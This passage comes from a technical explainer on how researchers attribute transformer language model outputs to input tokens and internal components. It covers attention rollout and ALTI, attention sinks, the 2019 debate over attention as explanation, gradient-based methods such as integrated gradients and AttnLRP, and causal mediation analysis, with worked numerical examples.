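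ALTI did well when its inventors, Ferrando and colleagues, compared it with other methods on BERT. They removed the tokens each method ranked highest, from 5% to 50% of the text, and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted class. On sentences from film reviews, the average fall was 0.317 for ALTI, 0.223 for the best gradient-based method and 0.074 for rollout. The distance measure accounts for much of the gain over earlier attention-based methods, since combining vector lengths across layers in the same way gave a fall of only 0.134.

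None of these measures depends on which output the researcher wants to explain, because they stop before the final step that turns the last vector into an answer. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge this limit for ALTI, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes it for rollout in image classifiers. In the country-capital prompt, the scores would be the same whether we asked why the model preferred Lima to Cairo or Lima to Peru.

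### Attention sinks

Language models also have tokens that, like BERT's separator, receive a lot of weight but contribute little. These are called attention sinks. The sink is usually the first token in the text, often a special marker for the beginning. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads in LLaMA and other widely used models.

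The usual explanation for attention sinks is that softmax weights must add up to one and can never be exactly zero, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to put its weight somewhere. Putting it on a token with a short value vector adds little to the output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that, in five open models, the sink's value vector was typically between 0.05 and 0.30 times as long as an ordinary one. In most of the image-processing models in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), sinks took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the output.

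Sinks distort an average over heads, but they do much more damage to rollout. A decoder-only model's first token can read only from itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) makes the related point that attention never updates this token, although every later token can read from it. In rollout's matrices, weight that reaches the first token therefore never leaves it. If every other position gives the first token a share $s$ of its attention in each layer, the total left for all the other tokens after $L$ layers is

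$$\left(1 - \frac{s}{2}\right)^{L}$$

With $s = 0.5$, this is 18% after six layers and 0.01% after 32. The real shares differ between layers, but the effect compounds in the same way. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without causal masking, but warned that both of their methods would favour early tokens in a decoder. They recommended first adjusting for how many positions each token can attend to.

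Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, found this collapse in practice. In Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, rollout put nearly all its weight on a few unimportant tokens and looked much the same for different texts. They then split rollout by the number of attention steps on each path. Sinks affected single-step paths least, and their effect grew with the number of steps.

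They also trained an image classifier to recognise which text an attention map came from, using maps from some models and testing on maps from others. With Qwen2-1.5B as the test model, accuracy was 52.6% for single-step paths, 27.9% for rollout and 22.6% for ALTI. This test favours maps that differ between texts but agree between models, so it is weak evidence of which method is more faithful.

*AtMan* compares rollout more directly with its own method. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, its version of rollout for models that generate text had a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for its own method. Rollout is still used, though some researchers now claim less for it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a summary of how attention passes information between inputs, and says that it does not track exactly how the model's internal vectors change.

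A sink can also mislead on a few-shot prompt. If the tokenizer adds no marker at the beginning, the first token of the country-capital prompt is "France". The France line could then rank highest just because it comes first, regardless of what the model learned from it.

*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* found that large weights were an imperfect guide to what a head reads, even after dropping the sink and rescaling the other weights. Some sinks also contribute to the head's output. In Gemma-4, some layers can't attend to the sink in the text, and the image sinks in those layers have value vectors of ordinary size and carry content. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions.

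Even a short vector can matter if many positions attend to it. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the sink as adding roughly the same vector to the output at every position. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that sink vectors point away from those of meaningful tokens. In its experiments, setting the sink's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model caused heads whose output had been small and unlike ordinary content to produce output that resembled it. The sink seems to have been suppressing information, which a score based on vector length would miss.

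A single correction for attention sinks is unlikely to work for all models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced GPT-2's sink to three interacting components, and disrupting any one of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. But each component is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks.

### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, the words with high weights should also score highly on gradient and leave-one-out measures. Giving the words very different weights should also change the prediction, because otherwise the new weights would explain it equally well. They found that neither condition held consistently and concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

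These experiments used small classifiers, not transformers. Most used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of those vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a label.

To test the first premise, Jain and Wallace used Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. These are some of the averages, with a range where the figure differed between the two classes:

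| Task | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradients, no LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Jain and Wallace concede that many irrelevant words could add noise and lower $\tau$. But noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than the agreement between attention and leave-one-out. A better explanation may be that in an LSTM, the vector at one word can contain information about all the others, so a weight on that vector is not a weight on that word alone. In the last column, where the models replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processed each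 word separately, attention agreed with gradients much more closely.

"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether changing only a trained model's attention weights would change its output. Randomly shuffling the weights often changed the output very little, even when one word had held most of the weight. The paper also searched for "adversarial" weights, which differed as much as possible from the originals while moving the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one negative film review, the model had put its weight on "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Putting the weight on "was" gave the same score.

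Such alternatives existed for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital notes that the model labelled as showing diabetes, probably because a few words there are strong evidence by themselves.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second experiment on two grounds. First, finding another possible explanation does not refute the original one. A film review averages about 179 words, and the classifier reduces them to a single number, so many sets of weights will produce the same result. Second, Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the model that makes them. The attention layer learned its weights together with the rest of the network, but the adversarial weights came from a separate search for each text, and nobody had shown that any one trained model would produce them all.

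In their own tests, they first checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all. Fixing all the weights to be equal lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. They set aside the two news datasets, since attention can hardly explain a prediction that doesn't need it. They also trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points. For texts that the model labelled as not showing diabetes, the weights varied a lot between copies, so Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights looked less remarkable there.

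Next, they trained a single adversarial model for each dataset to match the original model's predictions on all the texts while attending differently. They found such models. On IMDB, one reached an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with clearly different weights. The differences in weights were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text.

Finally, they tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They forced a simple network that sees each word without its context to use various sets of weights, and measured its F1 score:

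| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversarial weights were much worse on three of the four datasets. The diabetes comparison is not entirely fair, because the adversarial model's own score had already fallen to 0.690 at the setting used. On the two film-review datasets, the adversarial models were almost as accurate as the originals, but their weights were still poor guides. This is good evidence that learned weights reflect something about which words matter, though weights can be useful without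 being faithful.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention weights rank the vectors the layer reads by their influence on the output, whatever those vectors contain. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest. This method still overrides the model's own weights, but it removes information instead of searching for the most misleading alternative weights.

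"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) reports that zeroing the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than zeroing a random one. In 84% to 90% of test documents across four datasets, however, neither change altered the model's decision. The paper also compared attention and gradient-based rankings by removing items from the top of each ranking downwards until the decision changed. For every model that mixed words together before the attention layer, the gradient-based ranking changed the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without such mixing, attention was as good as gradients or better. The paper concludes that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

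### What carries over to transformers

In transformers too, attention weights should agree with leave-one-out, because influence is defined counterfactually. The 2019 correlations do not carry over, because an LSTM also mixes words together in its recurrent states, which its attention weights do not capture. In a transformer, attention heads do all the mixing between positions, so rollout and ALTI can at least try to trace it. The mixing still makes the weights of a single layer unreliable, as Abnar and Zuidema's near-zero correlations in the middle layers show.

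The second premise is weaker for transformers than the first. In the 2019 classifiers, the text could reach the label only through the one attention layer. A transformer has many heads, and the residual stream carries each position's vector past all of them. If shuffling one head's weights leaves the answer unchanged, other heads may have supplied the same information. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers could remove most heads without a catastrophic loss of performance. Changing one head at a time would therefore show no influence for many heads, including some that do useful work.

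Sinks cause a different problem for this premise. Moving weight between two tokens with short value vectors will barely change the output, while moving the same amount from the sink to Tokyo could change it a lot. The size of a change in the weights therefore can't be used to predict how much the output should change.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection about detached weights is probably stronger for transformers, because overwriting the weights in one layer gives later layers vectors that the model might never have produced itself. Overwriting still helps show what a head does, and causal mediation analysis uses it to treat attention as a mediator. But overwriting is weaker evidence about whether the original weights were a good explanation.

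Their point about multiple explanations applies equally here. In the prompt where the France line and the Japan line are each enough on their own, a head could read either one and support the same answer. Weights concentrated on the France line would correctly show what the head read, but not that the Japan line could have replaced it.

The equal-weights test has no direct equivalent for transformers. An LSTM classifier can often do without attention because the LSTM has already passed information between words before the attention layer, whereas a transformer needs attention to do this.

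### The case for attention

Attention weights are some evidence of influence, because a token can affect later positions only through attention. If every later position gave a token zero weight in every head and layer, the content of that token could not affect the answer. Softmax weights never reach zero, so in practice this holds only approximately, and a small weight on a value vector with a large norm can still matter. A large weight does not guarantee that the token affects the answer. For a single head, the weights are the exact proportions in which it reads from each position.

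Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, make a more ambitious case. They argue that an attention matrix contains evidence about causal relations between the tokens. They start from a structural causal model, in which each variable depends on its direct causes plus a disturbance of its own. With variables $X$, disturbances $U$, a matrix $G$ of direct effects and a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ that scales the disturbances, the linear version is

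$$X = GX + \Lambda U, \qquad \text{so} \qquad X = (I-G)^{-1}\Lambda U$$

The matrix $(I-G)^{-1}\Lambda$ gives the total effect of each disturbance on each variable, through every chain of causes. An attention layer computes its outputs as $Z = AV$, where $A$ is the attention matrix and $V$ holds the value vectors. This has the same form, with $A$ in place of the total-effect matrix. If the value vectors of different tokens are uncorrelated and equally variable, the covariance of the outputs is $AA^\top$.

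Rohekar and colleagues use $AA^\top$ to calculate partial correlations, which indicate whether two tokens are still related when others are held fixed. A standard causal discovery algorithm then uses these correlations to produce a family of possible causal graphs. This is meant to filter out words that get a high weight only because they are correlated with a word that matters.

One study used a causal method to find the smallest set of words whose masking would change a BERT model's classification of a film review. For reviews of 20 tokens, the method needed 2.8 words on average, compared with 5.5 for a search guided by raw attention weights. For reviews of 60 tokens, the averages were 3.5 and 13.1. In one negative review, the raw-attention searches added "pizza" and "cinema" to "bad", while the causal method chose "bad" and "but".

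The theory behind these results relies on the strong assumptions that a causal model of this kind generated each training text and that the transformer's last layer represents each token uniquely. The graph it recovers describes how the text came about, which need not be how the transformer reached its answer. The masking test connects the two. The assumption about value vectors is also doubtful for today's language models, because a sink's value vector is much shorter than the others and points in an unusual direction.

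## Gradient-based measures

Rollout and ALTI give the same scores whichever answer the researcher asks about. Gradients depend on the answer, because backpropagation starts from a chosen output $F$, such as the logit for "Lima", and works backwards to the input. Every deep learning library includes backpropagation because it is used to train networks. Here the researcher differentiates with respect to the input embeddings instead of the weights.

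### A small change and a removal

The gradient $\nabla_{x_i}F$ has one entry for each number in the embedding $x_i$ of token $i$, namely the slope of $F$ with respect to that number. If the embedding changes by a small amount $\delta$,

$$F(x_i + \delta) \approx F(x_i) + \nabla_{x_i}F \cdot \delta$$

The approximation gets better as $\delta$ shrinks, but a text can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. An embedding slightly different from Tokyo's doesn't belong to any word. Removing "Tokyo" or replacing it with "Asia" is a large change to the input, and the gradient at the original input can be a poor guide to how the output will change.

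Two simple scores turn the gradient into one number per token:

$$\text{GradNorm}_i = \|\nabla_{x_i}F\|_1, \qquad \text{Grad}\times\text{Input}_i = \nabla_{x_i}F \cdot x_i$$

Gradient norm adds up the absolute slopes, so it measures sensitivity and is never negative. It can't distinguish a token that supports the answer from one that counts against it. Gradient times input has a sign. Setting $\delta = -x_i$ in the approximation shows that it is a straight-line estimate of how much $F$ would fall if the token's embedding became zero. The two scores can disagree completely:

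```
embedding (4, 1), gradient (0.5, −2)
gradient norm:         0.5 + 2 = 2.5
gradient times input:  0.5 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 0
```

The same estimate works for internal vectors. Attribution patching applies it to a change in a head's output, as a fast approximation to the interventions in causal mediation analysis.

### Why this answer and not that one

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last token before the prediction, here "from". That token explains why the next word ends in "-ing", but not why the model preferred "barking" to "crying" or "walking". Yin and Neubig therefore differentiate the target's logit minus the logit of a chosen alternative, which they call the foil. They find that "dog" pushes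 the model towards "barking" when the foil is "crying", and that "stop" does so when the foil is "walking".

Because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, the contrastive version of gradient times input is just one score minus another. With invented numbers for the country-capital prompt:

| Token | Score for Lima | Score for Cairo | Lima minus Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|
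| Last arrow | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Peru | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.1 |

The arrow raises the logits of cities in general, so its contribution cancels in the difference between two cities' logits. Gradient norm needs more care, because subtracting the two logits' gradient norms does not generally give the gradient norm of their difference.

Yin and Neubig tested this on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo with sentences in which a grammatical rule identifies the word that determines the prediction, as "teenagers" determines "themselves". Contrastive scores generally picked out that word better than plain ones, and for most methods the advantage grew with the distance between the word and the prediction. Yin and Neubig also asked ten machine learning graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The explanations helped only a little. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation,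 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Saturation

Contrast changes the question but still relies on slopes at a single point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show what can go wrong with the function

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x)$$

Gradient norm and gradient times input can both miss a decisive input when the function has saturated. For example, a function might rise in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stay flat after that. At $x = 2$ its slope is zero, so both measures give a score of zero, even though setting $x$ to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0.

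Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slopes along the way from a baseline input $x'$, which stands for the absence of information, to the real input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A computer replaces the integral with an average over $m$ points. For the function above, with a baseline of 0 and four points:

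```
position on the path:   0.25   0.75   1.25   1.75
slope:                  1      1      0      0
score = average slope 0.5 × distance 2 = 1
```

For a text, the calculation covers every number in every token's embedding, and a token's score is the sum of the results for the numbers in its embedding.

The redundant France and Japan lines from earlier are also a case of saturation. Let $u$ and $v$ be the degree to which each line is present, from 0 to 1. The function $-2 + 4\min(1, u + v)$ reproduces the log-odds in all four rows of the table. The function is flat when both lines are present, so both gradients are zero, as were both leave-one-out scores. On the straight path from no lines to both, the gradient for each line is 4 for the first half and zero for the second, so integrated gradients gives each line 2, the same as Shapley averaging.

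Integrated gradients and Shapley averaging can divide credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$ along the straight path from the baseline to the input. Shapley averaging gives each variable half the credit because neither has any effect without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

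### Completeness

Integrated gradients always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the change in output from the baseline to the real input. This property is called completeness, and the proof is short. Let $\varphi(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the path. By the chain rule,

$$\varphi'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $\varphi(1) - \varphi(0)$ on the left, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the sum of the integrated gradients on the right. Since $\varphi(1) = F(x)$ and $\varphi(0) = F(x')$, the integrated gradients sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.

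Completeness can be used to check the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the attributions to within 5% of the true difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise adding steps if the sum is off.

The fact that integrated gradients scores sum to the correct total is weak evidence that the individual scores are right, because the proof works equally well for a curved path, which would give the same total but divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with the same values and interchangeable roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that several sets of axioms lead to the straight path, but that each of these results fixes the class of methods and the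 path in advance.

It's also debatable whether influence should add up at all. Leave-one-out gives the France and Japan lines scores of zero each, while completeness requires them to add up to 4. But each zero is the correct effect of removing that line alone.

### Choosing a baseline

The baseline can change which input ranks first. Take $F = x_1x_2$ with an input of (3, 2), so that $F = 6$:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
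|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Each row satisfies completeness. A black image is a natural baseline for image models. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words vectors with small norms. They acknowledge that this isn't a valid text input. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) also used integrated gradients with a zero baseline and 50 steps to find which words made Phi-3 models classify a prompt as a test.

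The alternatives also have problems. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four baselines for RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words: zeros, the mask token, the padding token (which fills up short inputs) and the average embedding. The mask token makes sense for RoBERTa because it stood in for missing words throughout training, but models that predict the next word have no such token. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) left integrated gradients out of its comparison partly because users can't tune the baseline without a known right answer.

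A variant called sequential integrated gradients uses a separate path for each word, running from the mask token to the word while the rest of the text stays fixed. By completeness, a word's score before any rescaling equals the change in output from masking that word alone, which one extra forward pass per word would measure directly.

For few-shot prompts, the baseline could also be another prompt, such as the same countries paired with continents ("France → Europe", "Japan → Asia"). The total then measures how much more the model favours Lima after seeing capitals than after seeing continents. The scores of single tokens are harder to interpret. "Peru" appears in both prompts, so $x_i - x'_i$ is zero and its score is zero too, although the answer depends on it. The two prompts must also line up token for token, and they don't if "Europe" is one token and the capital it replaces is two.

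Halfway along the straight path, the model receives the average of the vectors for "Paris" and "Europe" in one position and the average of those for "Tokyo" and "Asia" in another. No text produces those vectors, so the out-of-distribution objection applies here too. The total is a real effect because both ends of the path are real prompts, but how the method divides that total depends on gradients at inputs the model never receives in use. Shapley averaging over whole lines would use only real text, though many of its prompts would mix capitals with continents.

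*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in masked positions. It draws the path between internal activations instead, from those the model computes with the prompt masked to those it computes with the prompt present. This avoids blending words, but the points in between may still be states that no input produces. The scores add up to the effect of inserting the prompt. In deeper layers, some of that total will probably be assigned to the positions of generated tokens, because information from the prompt has already reached them.

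### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) keeps the backward pass but replaces gradients with rules for dividing "relevance" among inputs. It starts with the answer's logit as the total relevance and moves back one operation at a time, dividing the relevance of each output among its inputs. For a weighted sum $z = \sum_i w_ix_i$, input $i$ gets a fraction $w_ix_i/z$ of the relevance of $z$. If the sum is 6 − 2 = 4 and has relevance 4, the inputs get 6 and −2. Ideally, the total relevance stays the same in every layer, a property called conservation.

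For weighted sums, this gives the same result as gradient times input. The two methods differ for the other operations in a transformer, and *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) introduces new rules for those operations.

Plain gradients fail most clearly at normalisation. Before each block, the model rescales the input vector to a standard size, so doubling every entry leaves the result unchanged. The slope in the vector's own direction is therefore zero, and gradient times input, summed over the entries, is almost zero however important the vector is. AttnLRP avoids this by treating the scaling factor as a constant and passing the relevance through unchanged.

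When two quantities are multiplied, gradient times input counts their product twice. For example, an attention weight of 0.5 times a value of 4 gives an output of 2. The weight's gradient is 4 and the value's gradient is 0.5, so each gets a score of 2, and the scores total 4. AttnLRP gives each factor half of the output, so both get 1.

In the softmax, the slope of an attention weight $a_i$ with respect to its own query-key score $z_i$ is $a_i(1 - a_i)$. When a head gives one token nearly all its weight, this slope is close to zero, even though the token is all that the head is reading. AttnLRP's rule is

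$$R_{z_i} = z_i\Big(R_{a_i} - a_i\sum_j R_{a_j}\Big)$$

where $R$ is relevance. Take two tokens with scores of 4 and 0, which gives weights of 0.98 and 0.02, and suppose that a relevance of 1 arrives at the first weight. Only about 0.07 continues to the scores. AttnLRP assigns the other 0.93 to a constant term, on the grounds that a softmax gives positive weights even when every score is zero. As Arras and colleagues point out, this rule is gradient times input for that one layer, so the softmax still saturates. What protects AttnLRP is that half of the relevance never enters the softmax.

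For one attention head, the backward pass goes as follows:

1. Divide the relevance of each number in the head's output among the positions it read from, in proportion to the weight times the value at each position.
2. Give half of each share to the value vector and half to the attention weight.
3. Pass the value's half back through the value matrix to the residual stream at the position the head read.
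4. Pass the weight's half through the softmax rule to the query-key scores.
5. Split what remains equally between the query, at the reading position, and the key, at the position read, and pass both back to the residual stream.

Arras and colleagues showed that ordinary backpropagation produces these scores after a few changes to the forward calculation that leave the model's output the same. At a product, for example, the software computes half of the result normally and treats the other half as a constant.

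### How well the scores hold up

Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of the model's output. A larger area is better, and random scores gave about zero. On film reviews with Llama 2-7b, gradient times input scored 0.12, integrated gradients with 20 steps 1.23 and AttnLRP 2.50. On next-word prediction for Wikipedia articles, the scores were 0.18, 4.05 and 10.93. Integrated gradients was inconsistent on question answering. Its top-ranked token lay in the annotated answer 68% of the time with Mixtral 8x7b but only 10% with Flan-T5-XL, where gradient times input reached 60%.

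Arras and colleagues asked how often a verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens when a model chose between a singular and a plural verb:

| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% |
| Gradient norm | 78% | 59% | 28% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| Random scores | 8% | 28% | 24% |

They could not explain why the results differed so much between model families. This test measures agreement with grammar, so it is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

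Unlike gradients, relevance propagation scores can depend on how a programmer wrote the calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Grouped as (2 × 3) × 4, the halving rule gives the numbers scores of 6, 6 and 12, in order. Grouped as 2 × (3 × 4), it gives them 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 with either grouping.

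They also compared AttnLRP with an older variant, CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights constant and sends all the relevance through the value vectors. With BERT on short film reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On longer reviews, the two LRP variants scored 0.26 and 0.25. Achtibat and colleagues found that AttnLRP clearly outperformed CP-LRP on Llama 2 and Mixtral, so the better rule for the softmax may depend on the model and the test. *Revisiting LRP* identifies another problem with the existing rules, which ignore positional encodings and so break conservation of relevance.

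A newer method aims at the effect of removal directly. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, run the model on the original prompt and again with the tokens under study replaced by an end-of-text token. The backward pass then uses the average slope between the two runs instead of the slope at one point. For the saturated function above, that slope is (1 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 0.5, which recovers the full effect. At a product, each factor's change counts at the average value of the other:

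```
weight 0.2 → 0.8, value 1 → 3, so the output goes from 0.2 to 2.4
credit to the weight:  0.6 × 2   = 1.2
credit to the value:   2   × 0.5 = 1.0      total 2.2
```

The scores add up to the measured change. On Qwen3-8B, this method did better than AttnLRP on 12 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks in a test that deletes the highest-ranked tokens. The test suits this method, which divides up the effect of masking. The method still needs a baseline, and it splits joint changes equally by convention.

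### What each method costs

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm or gradient times input, plain or contrastive | 1 | 1 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1 |
| DeltaTrace | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, $m$ steps | $m$ | $m$ |
| Sequential integrated gradients, $n$ words | $nm$ | $nm$ |
| Leave-one-out, $n$ parts | $n + 1$ | 0 |

Gradients save a lot of computation on long documents but not on short few-shot prompts. Leave-one-out can score the three demonstrations in the country-capital prompt with four forward passes, far fewer than integrated gradients needs with 50 steps.

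## Causal mediation analysis

Removing or swapping a demonstration can show that it affected the answer, but not how the effect travelled through the model. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a chosen intermediate step, called the mediator. In a language model, the mediator is usually an internal component such as an attention head. The definitions come from medical statistics, where the same problem arises with drugs and their side effects.

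### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2001, describes a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The drug can therefore affect the disease both directly and through the aspirin.

Let $A(1)$ be the amount of aspirin a patient would take on the drug and $A(0)$ the amount without it. Let $Y(d, a)$ be the patient's recovery with drug status $d$ (1 or 0) and aspirin intake $a$. Then

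$$\text{TE} = Y(1, A(1)) - Y(0, A(0))$$
$$\text{NDE} = Y(1, A(0)) - Y(0, A(0))$$
$$\text{NIE} = Y(0, A(1)) - Y(0, A(0))$$

The total effect (TE) is the difference in outcome between the patient on the drug and the same patient off it. The natural direct effect (NDE) is the change from the off-drug outcome when the patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have without it. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the change from the off-drug outcome when the patient doesn't get the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have on it. A manufacturer that wants to eliminate the drug's headache side effect needs to know the direct effect, because patients would then stop taking the extra aspirin.

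A natural direct effect keeps each patient's aspirin at that patient's own level, while a controlled direct effect fixes the same dose for everyone. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992 under the name "pure direct effect", and Pearl adopted their definition.

Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If we also assume that aspirin does nothing by itself:

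```
total effect:     drug and aspirin 1, neither 0      →  1
direct effect:    drug without aspirin 0, neither 0  →  0
indirect effect:  aspirin without drug 0, neither 0  →  0
```

The drug cures this patient, yet its direct and indirect effects are both zero. Pearl proved that the total effect of starting the drug always equals the indirect effect of starting it minus the direct effect of stopping it. Here, stopping the drug while keeping the aspirin takes recovery from 1 to 0, so the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1. In linear systems, stopping has exactly the opposite effect to starting, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

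Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both on and off the drug. Language models avoid this problem. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that a researcher can run the same model on any version of a sentence and set any internal component to the value it had in another run.

### Nurses and pronouns in GPT-2

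Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to study gender bias in GPT-2. They gave the model the prompt "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. The intervention was to replace "nurse" with "man".

| Prompt | p(he) | p(she) | Ratio of he to she |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

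They defined the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, because the ratio itself varies widely between sentences:

$$\text{TE} = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

(The probabilities give 93.8 if the two ratios aren't rounded first.) The direct and indirect effects use the same scale. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they ran the model on the nurse sentence with the neuron set to its value from the "man" sentence. If that raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the neuron's indirect effect would be 1. To measure the direct effect, they ran the model on the "man" sentence with the neuron held at its value from the nurse sentence.

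To study attention heads, they used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. The outcome was the ratio of the probability of "was screaming" to that of "was caring", and the intervention changed "she" to "he". They made each head's attention weights the mediator as follows:

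1. Run the model on the sentence with "he" and save the head's attention weights.
2. Run it on the sentence with "she" and record the ratio.
3. Run it on the sentence with "she" again, but replace the head's weights with the saved ones and let the later layers recompute.
4. Take the proportional change in the ratio as the head's indirect effect.

The value vectors in step 3 still come from the sentence with "she", so the score reflects only the change in the head's attention weights. The procedure also partly answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to detached weights, because the substitute weights come from the model's own run on an ordinary sentence. However, the model never produced those weights together with these value vectors.

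In GPT-2 small, changing the weights of 10 heads had as large an effect as changing all 144. The first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. In three other sizes of GPT-2, between 6% and 8% of the heads were enough. This was an early sign that a few heads can account for a behaviour, but it came from a model with 117 million parameters and from one kind of sentence. Vig and colleagues had also dropped sentences where the total effect was negative or small, which left 87 of 160 for GPT-2 small and raised the average total effect from 0.12 to 0.25. Many of the remaining heads reduced the effect, so the ten heads could match the full set without being the only ones that mattered.

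### Activation patching

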